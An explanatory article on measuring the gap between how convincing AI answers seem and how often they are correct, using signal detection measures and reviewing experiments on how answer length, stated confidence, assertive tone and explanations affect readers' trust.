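# Measuring how convincing AI text is against how reliable it is

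## What it means for a text to be more convincing than it is reliable, and how the gap is measured

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. The resulting prose is usually fluent whether or not it is correct. A model can give a wrong drug dose in the same assured tone as the right one. Most readers can't quickly check the answer, so they judge it by how it looks and sounds, and by what they already know.

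Researchers compare perceived credibility, which is how likely a reader thinks a text is to be correct, with accuracy, which is how often texts of that kind are correct. Because any one answer is either right or wrong, the comparison needs a set of answers. A model is more convincing than it is reliable if readers believe its answers more often than the answers are right. Both quantities have to come from the same answers, because comparing a survey of how much people trust chatbots with a chatbot's exam score doesn't show whether people trust the answers that are right.

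Much evaluation of language models covers only credibility, or something close to it. In a preference vote, a person sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one, for any reason. In training on human feedback, developers collect such choices or ratings and adjust the model to produce more of what people favored. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, suspect that this kind of training is one reason why a model's explanations persuade people even when its answer is wrong. Voters may well reward correctness when they notice it, but they may also reward a friendly tone, and a vote count doesn't separate the two.

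Distinguishing how convincing a text is from how reliable it is requires a rater and a reference label. The rater judges the answer and may be a member of the public, a specialist or, in some studies, another language model. The reference label is a verdict on whether the answer is correct, which the evaluation treats as the truth. It may come from an answer key, a calculation or a panel of experts. Experts can disagree, and studies usually report how much they agree using kappa (κ), which measures agreement beyond chance.

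### Authorship, belief and truth

Studies of machine-written text often fail to separate who wrote the text, whether readers believe it, and whether it is true. In a common experiment, participants label a news item "real" or "fake." "Fake" can mean either that a machine wrote the item or that the event never happened, so a participant who suspects that an AI wrote an accurate report can't express this clearly with either label.

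Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, built a study platform called JudgeGPT that measures separately who people think wrote a text and how far they believe it. Each participant reads a short news fragment and sets three sliders from 0 to 100: one from "certainly machine" to "certainly human," one from "certainly fake" to "certainly legitimate," and one for how familiar the topic is. The fragments vary in origin and in truth, and the researchers know both, so they can compare the participant's first two ratings with who actually wrote the fragment and whether it is true.

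Participants gave human and machine fragments almost the same scores on the authorship slider (a difference of 0.04 standard deviations, p = .38). A companion paper by the same team, *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), shows why that result is weak evidence about belief. It counts a slider setting as correct if it fell on the right side of the midpoint. For truthful AI-written fragments, participants were right about the origin 44.6% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance, and right about the truth 65.8% of the time. For fake AI-written fragments, the figures were 58.6% and 75.1%. Accuracy at spotting fake news fell from 71.2% in the first ten responses of a session to 60.9% in responses 21 to 30, while accuracy about authorship stayed near 56%.

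The design deserves more weight than the numbers. *Can Humans Tell?* reports 2,318 judgments from 1,054 people, or about two each, but it also reports a minimum of five fragments per person and a median of twelve. *Interrupting the Chain* cites the same archived dataset but reports 2,438 judgments from 504 people. The papers also disagree on whether people familiar with fake news judge it better. One reports a correlation of .35 between familiarity and accuracy about authorship, while the other finds correlations below .12. About 98% of the fragments came from language models, so if participants saw fragments in that proportion, fewer than 50 judgments were of human-written text.

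People using a chatbot already know who wrote the answer, so authorship is mostly irrelevant. That leaves whether they believe the answer and whether it is true, and the measures below all compare the two.

### Counting what raters accept

If raters either accept an answer as correct or reject it, comparing their judgments with the reference labels gives four possible outcomes. Signal detection theory, which describes how people pick faint signals out of noise, has a name for each. *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* applies these names to news, with true information as the signal. Accepting something true is a hit, and rejecting it is a miss. Accepting something false is a false alarm, and rejecting it is a correct rejection.

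Four rates follow from the counts:

- approval rate = accepted answers ÷ all answers
- hit rate = accepted right answers ÷ all right answers
- false acceptance rate = accepted wrong answers ÷ all wrong answers
- false trust = accepted wrong answers ÷ all accepted answers

The false acceptance rate and false trust are easy to confuse because both count wrong answers that users accept, but they divide by different totals. The false acceptance rate is the share of all wrong answers that users accept. Palod and colleagues define false trust as the probability that an answer is incorrect given that the user deemed it correct, so its total is all the answers users accept.

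The table compares two invented models that each answer 100 questions. Model A gets 80 right, and raters accept 72 of those and 10 of the 20 wrong answers. Model B gets 60 right, and raters accept 54 of those and 28 of the 40 wrong answers. The last column shows model A's raters judging a less accurate model, a case discussed later. The two bottom rows are the signal detection measures d′ and c.

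| | Model A | Model B | Model A's raters, accuracy cut to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers (accepted) | 80 (72) | 60 (54) | 50 (45) |
| Wrong answers (accepted) | 20 (10) | 40 (28) | 50 (25) |
| Approval rate | 82% | 82% | 70% |
| Hit rate | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| False acceptance rate | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| False trust | 12% | 34% | 36% |
| Raters' verdicts that match the label | 82% | 66% | 70% |
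| Sensitivity d′ | 1.28 | 0.76 | 1.28 |
| Criterion c | −0.64 | −0.90 | −0.64 |

The models would tie at 82% if ranked by approval, but about one in eight accepted answers from model A is wrong, compared with about one in three from model B.

The simplest way to measure the gap is to subtract accuracy from approval, which gives an excess of 2 percentage points for A and 22 for B. This identifies B as the model that convinces more than it should. But it makes A's raters look more accurate than they were. They rejected 8 right answers and accepted 10 wrong ones, and most of those 18 mistakes cancel in the subtraction.

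### Sensitivity and criterion

Raters can accept many wrong answers for two reasons, which Gawronski, Nahon and Ng describe for news in *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions*. People who can't tell true from false accept many falsehoods and reject many truths, while people inclined to accept whatever they read accept many of both. The two problems can change independently and have different remedies.

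Signal detection theory gives each of these a number. It assumes that every answer leaves the rater with some amount of felt correctness, which can be high or low. Right answers leave more of it on average, but the two groups overlap, because some errors sound excellent and some right answers sound odd. The rater sets a threshold and accepts whatever lies above it. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, two rates are enough to work them out:

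d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false acceptance rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false acceptance rate)]

Here z is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.7) is about 0.52 and z(0.9) is about 1.28. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) uses the same two formulas to study when language models choose to act, and there too a positive c means caution.

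For model A, d′ is 1.28 − 0, or 1.28, and c is −0.64. For model B, d′ is 1.28 − 0.52, or 0.76, and c is −0.90. Both values of c are negative, so both sets of raters lean toward accepting answers. B's raters lean further toward accepting and are worse at telling B's right answers from its wrong ones.

A d′ of zero means that raters accept right and wrong answers at the same rate. In the first study of *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, participants accepted 46% of true items and 28% of false ones, with an average d′ of 0.52. In the second study, participants accepted 66% of true items and 24% of false ones, and the d′ calculated from those rates is about 1.1.

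The criterion, c, depends on how persuasive the texts are as well as how strict the raters are, though psychologists usually treat it as a trait of the rater. Suppose an editor polishes all of model A's answers, right and wrong alike, and this makes each one seem more correct to raters by half a standard deviation. If the raters keep their old threshold, the hit rate rises from 90% to 96% and the false acceptance rate from 50% to 69%. Sensitivity (d′) stays at 1.28 and c falls by 0.5, exactly as it would if the raters had become more lenient. Nobody can tell from the rates alone which of the two happened. An experiment can separate them by randomly assigning comparable raters to plain and polished versions of the same answers. If c is lower for the polished versions and d′ is unchanged, the polish has made the answers more convincing but no more reliable.

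Palod and colleagues asked 125 high-school graduates, in five groups of 25, to judge AI answers to hard entrance-exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants who also saw the model's full reasoning trace (the intermediate text it writes before answering) accepted 75% of the right answers and 54% of the wrong ones. Participants who saw arguments for and against the answer accepted 67.7% and 46.9%. Both groups judged 60.4% of the answers correctly. The formulas give nearly equal sensitivities, 0.57 with the trace and 0.54 with the two-sided arguments, but the criterion was lower with the trace (−0.39, compared with −0.19), which means that participants who saw the trace were more inclined to accept an answer.

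Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided arguments truly improved people's ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. That is hard to support using d′, a measure of this ability, because people shown the trace did as well as those shown the two-sided arguments, and both groups did better than the group shown only the answer, whose d′ was 0.16. Each rate is based on about a hundred judgments, so each d′ has a standard error of nearly 0.2. The study is too small to rank the conditions by d′.

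Small numbers of items also make d′ hard to calculate. A rater who accepts every right answer has a hit rate of 1, and z(1) is infinite, so researchers either pool raters or apply a fixed correction that moves extreme rates away from 0 and 1. *Investigation of relation between cyber hygiene and news veracity judgements* used four true and two false news items, so each participant could get only three possible scores on the false ones. It reports a d′ of 0.33, but putting its average rates directly into the formula gives about 0.74. Individual scores based on so few items could easily produce a difference of that size. The study also treats false news as the signal, so its c of −0.23 indicates a tendency to call news false, and the sign would flip if true news were the signal.

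### What happens when the model's accuracy changes

Suppose model A's raters judge 100 answers from a worse model, one that is right half the time. If they still accept 90% of right answers and half of wrong ones, they accept 45 right answers and 25 wrong ones. False trust rises from 12% to 36%, because 25 of the 70 accepted answers are wrong. The false acceptance rate and d′ stay the same, because each rate used to calculate them is based only on right answers or only on wrong ones.

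With a for the model's accuracy, H for the hit rate and F for the false acceptance rate, the relation is:

false trust = (1 − a)F ÷ [aH + (1 − a)F]

If the model is instead right 95% of the time, the same raters' false trust is under 3%, because they see fewer errors even though they are no better at catching them. Palod and colleagues fixed accuracy at 50% because, with a nearly perfect model, people who believe everything are right most of the time, and every way of presenting the answers looks safe. Their false-trust figures, which run from about 41% to 47%, therefore apply to a model that fails half the time, and have to be recomputed with the formula for a better model.

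The share of correct verdicts has a similar weakness. It falls from 82% to 70% when A's accuracy drops, even though the raters are equally skilled in both cases. *Deceptively simple*, on the detection of lies, warns against using this measure whenever true and false messages are unequal in number, because a receiver who tends to believe everyone will score well on a set that is mostly true. Someone who accepted all of model A's original answers without reading them would be right 80% of the time, compared with 82% for the raters who read them.

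False trust can be misleading in the opposite way. A rater who accepts one right answer and rejects the other 99 answers, 79 of them right, has a false trust of zero.

The calculation assumes that raters behave the same way after errors become common, but they may not. People who see many errors can grow suspicious, and tiredness also affects their judgments. Loth and colleagues found that participants in the JudgeGPT study increasingly defaulted to "fake" after about 30 fragments. An experiment that changes the share of wrong answers should therefore measure the hit rate and the false acceptance rate again.

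### When raters give degrees of belief

Accept-or-reject verdicts don't show how sure the rater was. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked participants to estimate the probability that a model's answer was correct, and scored those estimates in two ways.

Calibration error measures whether the probabilities are the right size. The researcher sorts the judgments into bins by stated confidence, say 0–10%, 10–20% and so on. In each bin b, the researcher compares the average confidence with the share of answers that were correct, and then averages the differences with each bin weighted by its number of judgments, n_b, out of N in all:

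calibration error = Σ (n_b ÷ N) × |average confidence in b − accuracy in b|

If a reader gives 50 answers a 90% chance of being right and another 50 a 60% chance, and 30 in each group are right, the reader's estimate is 30 points too high for the first group and correct for the second. The calibration error is the average of the two gaps, 15 points. It ignores the direction of each gap, so a reader who was too doubtful by the same amounts would get the same score. A researcher who wants to show overconfidence also has to report the signed differences.

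The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, measures how well readers' confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Among all pairs of one right and one wrong answer, it is the share in which the right answer got the higher confidence, with ties usually counted as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means every right answer got higher confidence than every wrong one.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve is easy to build from any rating scale. Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023), in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, explain the steps for ratings from 1 to 7. The first point counts only items rated 7 as accepted and plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate. If 5 of 20 right answers and 2 of 20 wrong ones got a 7, that point lies at 0.10 across and 0.25 up. The second point counts 6 and 7 as accepted, the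 third counts 5 to 7, and so on until every rating is included. Straight lines between the points form the curve, and the more it bows away from the diagonal, the better the raters separate right answers from wrong ones. Only the order of the ratings matters, so a scale from 0 to 6 used in the same way would give the same curve.

*Rejecting conspiracies doesn't necessarily mean that you're smart* gives two reasons to prefer the AUC to d′. The AUC doesn't assume bell curves, and it uses the whole rating scale. But it depends on how fine the scale is. With yes-or-no verdicts, the curve has only one point between its ends, and joining these points with straight lines gives an AUC of 0.70 for model A's raters and 0.60 for model B's. If the bell-curve model holds, the areas under the full curves would be about 0.82 and 0.70. An AUC from a yes-or-no task therefore should not be listed in the same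 column as one from a 100-point slider.

Either good calibration or good separation can occur without the other. A reader who gave every one of model A's answers an 80% chance of being right would have a calibration error of zero but an AUC of 0.5, so the ratings would not help anyone find the 20 errors. A reader who gave every right answer from model B 99% and every wrong one 98% would have a perfect AUC but a calibration error of almost 39 points. Steyvers and colleagues also scored the models' own confidence, which is the probability a model internally assigns to its answer. The calibration gap is the difference between the readers' calibration error and the model's, and the discrimination gap is the corresponding difference in AUC. The readers did worse than the models on both measures. In *Rethinking misinformation through plausibility estimation and confidence calibration*, Guigon,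 Geay and Charpentier propose that public education about misinformation should aim to improve calibration as well as the detection of falsehoods, since evidence is often too thin to judge a claim simply true or false.

### The argument over truth discernment

Psychologists and political scientists who study misinformation have already dealt with many of the same measurement problems. They call the ability to tell true news from false "truth discernment", and they have argued at length over how to score it.

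Many early studies showed people only false headlines. Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023), in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, object that this makes a person who distrusts all news look perceptive, and a warning that lowers belief in everything look like a success. They recommend that most studies of interventions also include true items, though they allow that a study may have a narrower aim, such as reducing the amount of false content in circulation. Their score is the average rating of true items minus the average rating of false ones, and they then look at each average separately. The subtraction gives both kinds of mistake equal weight, which is a value judgment, and they ask researchers to declare the weights in advance in a registered analysis plan. Both points apply to AI answers. Testing only wrong answers gives a false acceptance rate with nothing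 to compare it to, and whether rejecting a right answer is as bad as accepting a wrong one depends on whether the subject is medicine or trivia.

A difference in averages can hide which kind of mistake people make. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, imagine one study in which people accept 50% of true and 20% of false news, and another in which they accept 80% and 50%. The difference is 30 points and the sensitivity is 0.84 in both studies, but the response bias, c, is +0.42 in the first, where people lean toward doubt, and −0.42 in the second, where they lean toward belief. Pfänder and Altay therefore pair discernment with a second score for which kind of news people misjudge more. In their meta-analysis of 303 effects and 194,438 participants, people rated true news 1.12 standard deviations above false news and leaned slightly toward doubt.

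That lean depends on where the headlines came from. Most of the studies took their false items from fact-checkers' files. Three collected headlines automatically from news outlets as they appeared, and participants in those studies were less discerning and erred toward belief. All of these scores, including d′, describe how raters responded to a particular set of texts.

A more fundamental problem, according to Higham and colleagues, is that the difference in averages changes with how people use the rating scale. Higham had seen this effect when marking essays. After moving from Canada, where an average essay got about 70%, to Britain, where 70% is a top grade, he lowered his marks for a batch of essays without thinking any worse of them. To show how such habits affect discernment scores, the researchers modeled raters of constant ability using a scale from 1 to 7. The difference in average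 rating between true and false items was 0.997 when the raters spread their answers over the whole scale, 1.184 when they became stricter, and 2.180 when they used mostly 1s and 7s. The AUC varied by only 0.019 across the three cases.

They then reanalyzed an experiment on Bad News, an online game in which players spread fake news to learn its tricks. The game had seemed to improve discernment when measured by average ratings, but the AUC barely moved, from 0.82 to 0.83. The index of response bias rose from 0.11 to 0.25 because players had become more suspicious of everything.

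Others have since drawn the opposite conclusion with the same kind of analysis. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, reanalyzed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that such games and videos do improve discrimination, without adding suspicion. Two months later Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, reported no change in AUC or bias among 150 Indian participants. They were following up an Indian experiment that had found a clear improvement. Everyone in that experiment saw one set of headlines before the game and another after it, so the second set may simply have been easier. When Seabrooke and colleagues swapped the sets for half of their participants, they found no improvement. Their sample could reliably detect an effect of 0.30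 standard deviations, but two larger experiments in their table of earlier work show gains of 0.06, so a real but tiny benefit would be compatible with both papers.

What the two camps share is the method. Both now separate discrimination from bias, and the remaining quarrel is about what the game does.

Gawronski and colleagues describe a study in which American partisans either judged whether political items were true or decided whether to share them. Those judging truth told true items from false ones well, but those deciding what to share did no better than chance, even though people were choosier about what to share than about what to believe. Gawronski, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem*, review a longer series of such studies and add a third factor, people's readiness to accept what fits their views. Asking people which answer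 they prefer may draw as little on their knowledge as asking what they would share, so a study of credibility has to ask explicitly about correctness.

### Choosing what to report

The right measure depends on what someone wants to know. A company that wants to know how often customers will believe its chatbot can use the approval rate. A hospital worried about a rare but dangerous error needs the false acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong answers that readers accept. A person who has just accepted an answer and wants to know how likely it is to be wrong needs false trust, calculated at the model's actual accuracy on such questions. Either d′ or the AUC measures how well readers can tell good answers from bad. The criterion shows whether a new layout or tone has only made readers more willing to accept answers. Calibration error is the right measure if readers will act on stated probabilities,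 for instance by deciding at 70% to get a second opinion.

None of these measures can replace the others, as the invented models illustrate. Approval is 82% for both models, though one makes twice as many errors as the other. Sensitivity is 1.28 for model A's raters at both levels of accuracy, though their false trust triples from one level to the other. False trust is nearly the same for model B's raters (34%) as for model A's raters at 50% accuracy (36%), though model B's raters are much easier to fool.

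For accept-or-reject verdicts, every other figure in the table can be calculated from the model's accuracy, the hit rate and the false acceptance rate. Graded ratings require more data, because the AUC and calibration error depend on how raters spread their confidence. If a study publishes its raw counts or ratings, others can recompute all these figures and calculate the false trust to expect from a model that errs more or less often than the one in the experiment.

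## Controlled experiments that change how an answer is presented

Randomly assigning readers to different versions of the same answer, as in the earlier example of polished answers, can show whether presentation alone makes it more believable. Ordinary observation can't establish this, since people may trust a chatbot's long answers more than its short ones because the long answers are better.

These experiments are usually weakest in how the versions of an answer are written. Researchers tend to generate the versions with a language model, and a model told to sound unsure may also give different reasons or facts. Researchers can still tell that the versions caused the difference in belief, but not whether tone or content was responsible.

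### Length and stated confidence

In the main experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, 301 American participants each read a model's answers to 40 questions and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. Two models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. A small version of OpenAI's GPT-4o answered trivia questions in a few words.

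The researchers first measured how sure each model was. For multiple-choice questions, they took the highest probability that the model gave to any of the letters A to D. For trivia, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and took the probability that it gave to "true."

They then picked questions so that low, middling and high confidence came up about equally often. This gave readers plenty of wrong answers to catch, but it also lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on the trivia questions, from 85% on the original 5,000 to 63% on the 336 they kept. A reader who gave every answer an 85% chance of being right, matching the model's accuracy on the original set, would have a calibration error of 22 points on the chosen set. Some of the overconfidence found in the experiments may therefore come from the choice of questions.

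In the first experiment, 122 participants read default explanations, which the models write when simply asked to explain an answer. On the multiple-choice questions, participants mostly erred by believing the models too much.

In the second experiment, another 179 participants read explanations in nine styles, which combined three opening statements of confidence ("I am not sure," "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure") with three lengths. For GPT-3.5, the long version had a median of 115 words and the short one 34. The shortest version, at about 9 words, gave only the answer and the statement of confidence. Each question appeared about equally often in each style.

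Readers' confidence rose with every step up in stated confidence, and also with the length of the explanation. For length, the Bayes factor (how many times better the data fit an effect than no effect) was 25 for long explanations compared with short ones, and more than 100 for short explanations compared with the bare statement.

The extra words didn't help readers find the errors. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the bare statement, and a Bayes factor of 0.23 favors no difference by about four to one. Length therefore made both right and wrong answers more believable, as polish did in the earlier example. A later section covers length's effect on votes in public model comparisons. Both AUCs are a little lower than in the first experiment, probably because the stated confidence was unrelated to whether the answer was right and so added noise to people's estimates.

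Stated confidence should be more useful if it matches the model's own confidence. Steyvers and colleagues tested this with a rule for wording explanations: "not sure" if GPT-3.5's own confidence was 65% or less, "somewhat sure" if it was above 65% and up to 75%, and "sure" if it was higher. They took the ratings from the second experiment, kept those where the participant had happened to see the wording the rule would have chosen, and recalculated both measures. No participant saw a set of answers written according to the rule.

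| Model | Measure | Model's own confidence | Readers, default explanations | Readers, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Calibration error (points) | 10.4 | 26.4 | 15.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | AUC | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | Calibration error (points) | 15.4 | 29.1 | 22.5 |
| PaLM 2 | AUC | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o (small) | Calibration error (points) | 14.1 | 16.5 | 11.1 |
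| GPT-4o (small) | AUC | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

Matching the wording cut the calibration gap from 16.0 points to 4.6 for GPT-3.5 and from 13.7 to 7.1 for PaLM 2. On the trivia questions the gap started at just 2.4 points, and afterwards readers were better calibrated than the model, which had been somewhat underconfident. The discrimination gap shrank for all three models, by about a third for PaLM 2, half for GPT-4o and two-thirds for GPT-3.5.

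These gains are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the thresholds that worked best on the same ratings they then reported. Averaged over all the thresholds they tried, the AUC for GPT-3.5 was 0.649 and the calibration error was 20.3 points. Both are still better than with the default explanations, but the improvement is only a little over half as large.

The versions also differed in content as well as tone. To get an unsure explanation, the researchers asked the model to write why it was not sure, and it gave reasons for doubt. One short explanation of a physics problem about colliding carts starts with doubts about answer A, which is correct, and ends with the statement that the answer is D. In a further experiment with 81 people, the models instead reworded their default explanations to sound more or less sure. This kept the content closer to the original, and matched wording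 still gave AUCs of 0.678 for GPT-3.5 and 0.689 for PaLM 2, so wording itself seems to matter.

Knowing which answers to doubt did not help participants answer the questions themselves, which also required knowing the right answer. After rating each multiple-choice answer, they chose their own. In the GPT-3.5 experiments they got 51% right, compared with the model's 52%. Matched wording did not improve their accuracy.

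All three models are now several generations old, and newer ones get far more of these questions right. The calibration errors in the table apply only to those models and that set of questions. The effect of length concerns how readers respond, so it could well persist with newer models, but only a new experiment would show whether it does.

### Assertive answers and missed errors

An older experiment, *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), examined the errors people overlook. Five models summarized news articles, described products and answered how-to questions. They did this with a hidden instruction to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively," with one to respond in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way," or with neither. Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, then marked whether each response contained a factual error.

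The firmer the tone, the fewer errors they reported. They marked factual errors in 7.1% of cautious responses, 4.3% of baseline responses and 2.2% of assertive ones. The researchers checked a sample of about 60 responses per version themselves and found the opposite trend, with errors in 12.5%, 20.3% and 24.6%. The crowdworkers' rate was thus more than half of the researchers' rate for cautious responses and about a tenth of it for assertive ones. (These figures leave out responses in which the model refused the request, which happened in 24% of cautious responses and 3.5% of baseline ones.)

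Crowdworkers had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. But they earned £0.60 for checking two responses against a list of error types, and median pay was over £13 an hour, so the median worker spent less than three minutes on the pair. Few people can fact-check a product description and a how-to guide in that time, and it is easier to judge them by tone.

The contrast between crowdworkers and researchers is large in every version, but the change in the true error rate is uncertain. The rates of 12.5% and 24.6% are consistent with 6 errors in 48 responses and 14 in 57, a difference that chance could produce. Hosking and colleagues also checked the responses for errors themselves, which they acknowledge isn't strictly unbiased. They think the cautious responses contained fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims. If so, the crowdworkers' higher error count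 for those responses can't be due to more actual errors.

The researchers also varied how complex the language was, expecting long words and technical terms to make a text seem more knowledgeable. Crowdworkers reported factual errors at similar rates, in 5.1% of the simple responses and 4.4% of the complex ones.

### Detail and confidence together

Long answers usually contain more facts and sources. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, varied this detail separately from confidence. Sparse answers had one citation and one key fact, while detailed answers had at least two of each and at least two statistics. Both came in three tones, which were hedged (with phrases such as "it is not clear"), plain, and confident (with words such as "undoubtedly").

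The 304 participants saw all six combinations. Half of their 24 items were factual claims and half were opinions from an online debating forum. For each item, they set a slider from 0 to 100, read the AI's response and set the slider again. The researchers measured how far the slider moved toward the AI's position.

Plain answers shifted people's views most, by 15.6 points on average, followed by highly confident answers (13.2) and hedged ones (10.6). Plain answers were also more likely than hedged ones to make people change sides, but highly confident answers were not clearly more likely to do so.

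Detailed answers also produced more movement than sparse ones, by an estimated 3.72 points (standard error 1.16). This estimate is for hedged answers, the statistical model's baseline, but the researchers found no clear sign that the effect depended on tone. The paper gives the same average movement, 11.6 points, for sparse and detailed answers, which looks like a misprint. Its other averages imply an overall mean of about 13.1, so if 11.6 is right for sparse answers, the figure for detailed ones should be about 14.7.

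The two experiments used different middle levels, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with that of Steyvers and colleagues, who found that belief kept rising with stated confidence. Their middle level, "I am somewhat sure", is a mild hedge, while Wu and colleagues' middle version expressed neither confidence nor doubt, like most chatbot answers. In both experiments, hedging lowered belief. It is less clear what happens when a plain answer becomes emphatic. "Undoubtedly" slightly weakened the effect in Wu and colleagues' experiment, but the broader instruction to be assertive halved the errors that Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers reported.

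The experiment can't show whether any of these styles misleads people. The AI was always right on the factual claims, so moving toward its answer meant moving toward the truth, and participants' accuracy rose from 63.3% to 80.0%. With no wrong answers, there is no false acceptance rate to measure, and the opinions have no reference label. Hedging could be harmful in this design because it made people less willing to believe correct answers, but it could still be valuable with a model that hedges mainly when it is wrong.

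### Explanations of exam problems

Palod and colleagues did include wrong answers. They took their problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges because they wanted participants who could follow an explanation but not work out the answer themselves.

Each participant judged eight answers, four right and four wrong. Everyone saw the same four problems, plus four chosen at random from a larger set. Participants earned $0.25 for each correct verdict. The five groups differed only in what they saw with each answer: nothing, the model's full reasoning trace, a summary of that trace, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against it. The answers and traces came from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. Other models wrote the summaries and arguments.

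The paper reports precision and recall for each group. Recall is the hit rate, H. Precision, P, is the share of accepted answers that are right, or one minus false trust. Because half of the answers were wrong, precision equals H ÷ (H + F), where F is the false acceptance rate. Rearranging gives:

F = H × (1 − P) ÷ P

For the full trace, this is 0.760 × 0.421 ÷ 0.579, or 55.3%. The formulas in the previous section then give sensitivity and the criterion from H and F.

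| Shown with the answer | Precision | Recall (hit rate) | False acceptance rate | d′ | c | d′ from printed acceptance rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.3% | 60.9% | 53.4% | 0.19 | −0.18 | 0.16 |
| Argument for | 56.2% | 75.0% | 58.5% | 0.46 | −0.44 | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 59.1% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 | 0.54 |
| Summary of trace | 55.4% | 64.6% | 52.0% | 0.32 | −0.21 | 0.39 |
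| Full trace | 57.9% | 76.0% | 55.3% | 0.57 | −0.42 | 0.57 |

The last column uses acceptance rates from elsewhere in the paper, which differ slightly from the other set, apparently because the two sets are based on slightly different responses. For the full trace, 76.0% is consistent with 73 of 96 right answers and 75.0% with 75 of 100. The full trace and the two-sided arguments have about the same d′ by either calculation.

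Palod and colleagues found lower false trust with all four kinds of explanation (40.9% to 43.9%) than with the answer alone (47.3%), although they write that only the two-sided arguments lowered it. Both the two-sided arguments and the summary led people to accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones, although they write that only the two-sided arguments did both. With the summary, people accepted 66.0% of right answers and 51.0% of wrong ones, compared with 60.4% and 54.2% for the answer alone.

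The significance tests provide about as much evidence for showing people the full trace as for showing them two-sided arguments. The tests compare each of the other groups with the two-sided group. People who saw only the answer had 0.72 times the odds of a correct verdict (p = .032), while people who saw the full trace had 1.01 times the odds (p = .933). No test compares the trace with the answer alone, but dividing 1.01 by 0.72 gives an odds ratio of about 1.40. The odds ratio for two-sided arguments compared with the answer alone is 1.39.

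That evidence is weak. The result with p = .032 is one of fifteen tests and would not be significant after a standard correction for multiple tests. In a plain comparison of percentages, the two-sided arguments beat the answer alone by 7.3 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.6 to 17.0, which includes zero. The differences in d′ are less than two standard errors. The trace is 0.38 above the answer alone and the two-sided arguments are 0.35 above it, each with a standard error of about 0.26.

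Adding the case against an answer seems to make people less inclined to accept it. This claim is narrower and somewhat better supported. People who read only an argument in favor had 1.73 times the odds of accepting a wrong answer as people who read both sides (p = .017). This result would also not be significant after correcting for fifteen tests, but it is consistent with the criterion values, which are lowest for the one-sided argument and the full trace.

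Whether that is an improvement depends on how accurate the model is. At 50% accuracy, the two-sided arguments and the full trace gave the same share of correct verdicts. If the model were right 90% of the time and readers behaved as before, the published acceptance rates imply that they would judge 72% of answers correctly with the trace and 66% with the two-sided arguments, because most of their mistakes would be rejecting right answers. False trust would be about 7% with either display. These estimates give a reason to prefer the trace for an accurate model, unless accepting even one wrong answer would be very harmful.

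The explanations rank differently by how often participants found them helpful. In 83.0% of cases, participants said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 72.4% for the two-sided arguments, 64.0% for the summary and 56.5% for the full trace, which had the highest d′. People who called the trace helpful accepted 86.7% of answers, and those who didn't accepted 35.6%. This doesn't show that finding a trace helpful causes acceptance, because participants rated helpfulness after giving their verdict, and someone who has just rejected an answer has little reason to call its reasoning helpful.

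### Separating the answer from its explanation

An explanation always comes with an answer, and the answer alone may change a person's mind. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separated the two effects by showing the AI's answer before the explanation. The 27 participants, all master's students, worked on visual puzzles, picking the missing panel in a grid of shapes. They first chose an answer and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They could revise both after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation. Some explanations were short texts by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and others were heatmaps marking the parts of the picture that most affected a specialized image model.

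| | Before AI | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Average confidence (1–5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer improved people's accuracy without making them more confident. The explanation raised their confidence (p = .010), while their accuracy fell slightly, a change that was not statistically significant (p = .960). Accuracy didn't improve even when the AI was wrong and an explanation might have exposed the mistake.

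The stages always came in the same order, which weakens the case against explanations. Everyone who saw the puzzle a third time also saw an explanation, so some of the added confidence may come from having more time or settling on an answer. A group that saw the puzzle a third time without an explanation would have separated these effects from the effect of the explanation.

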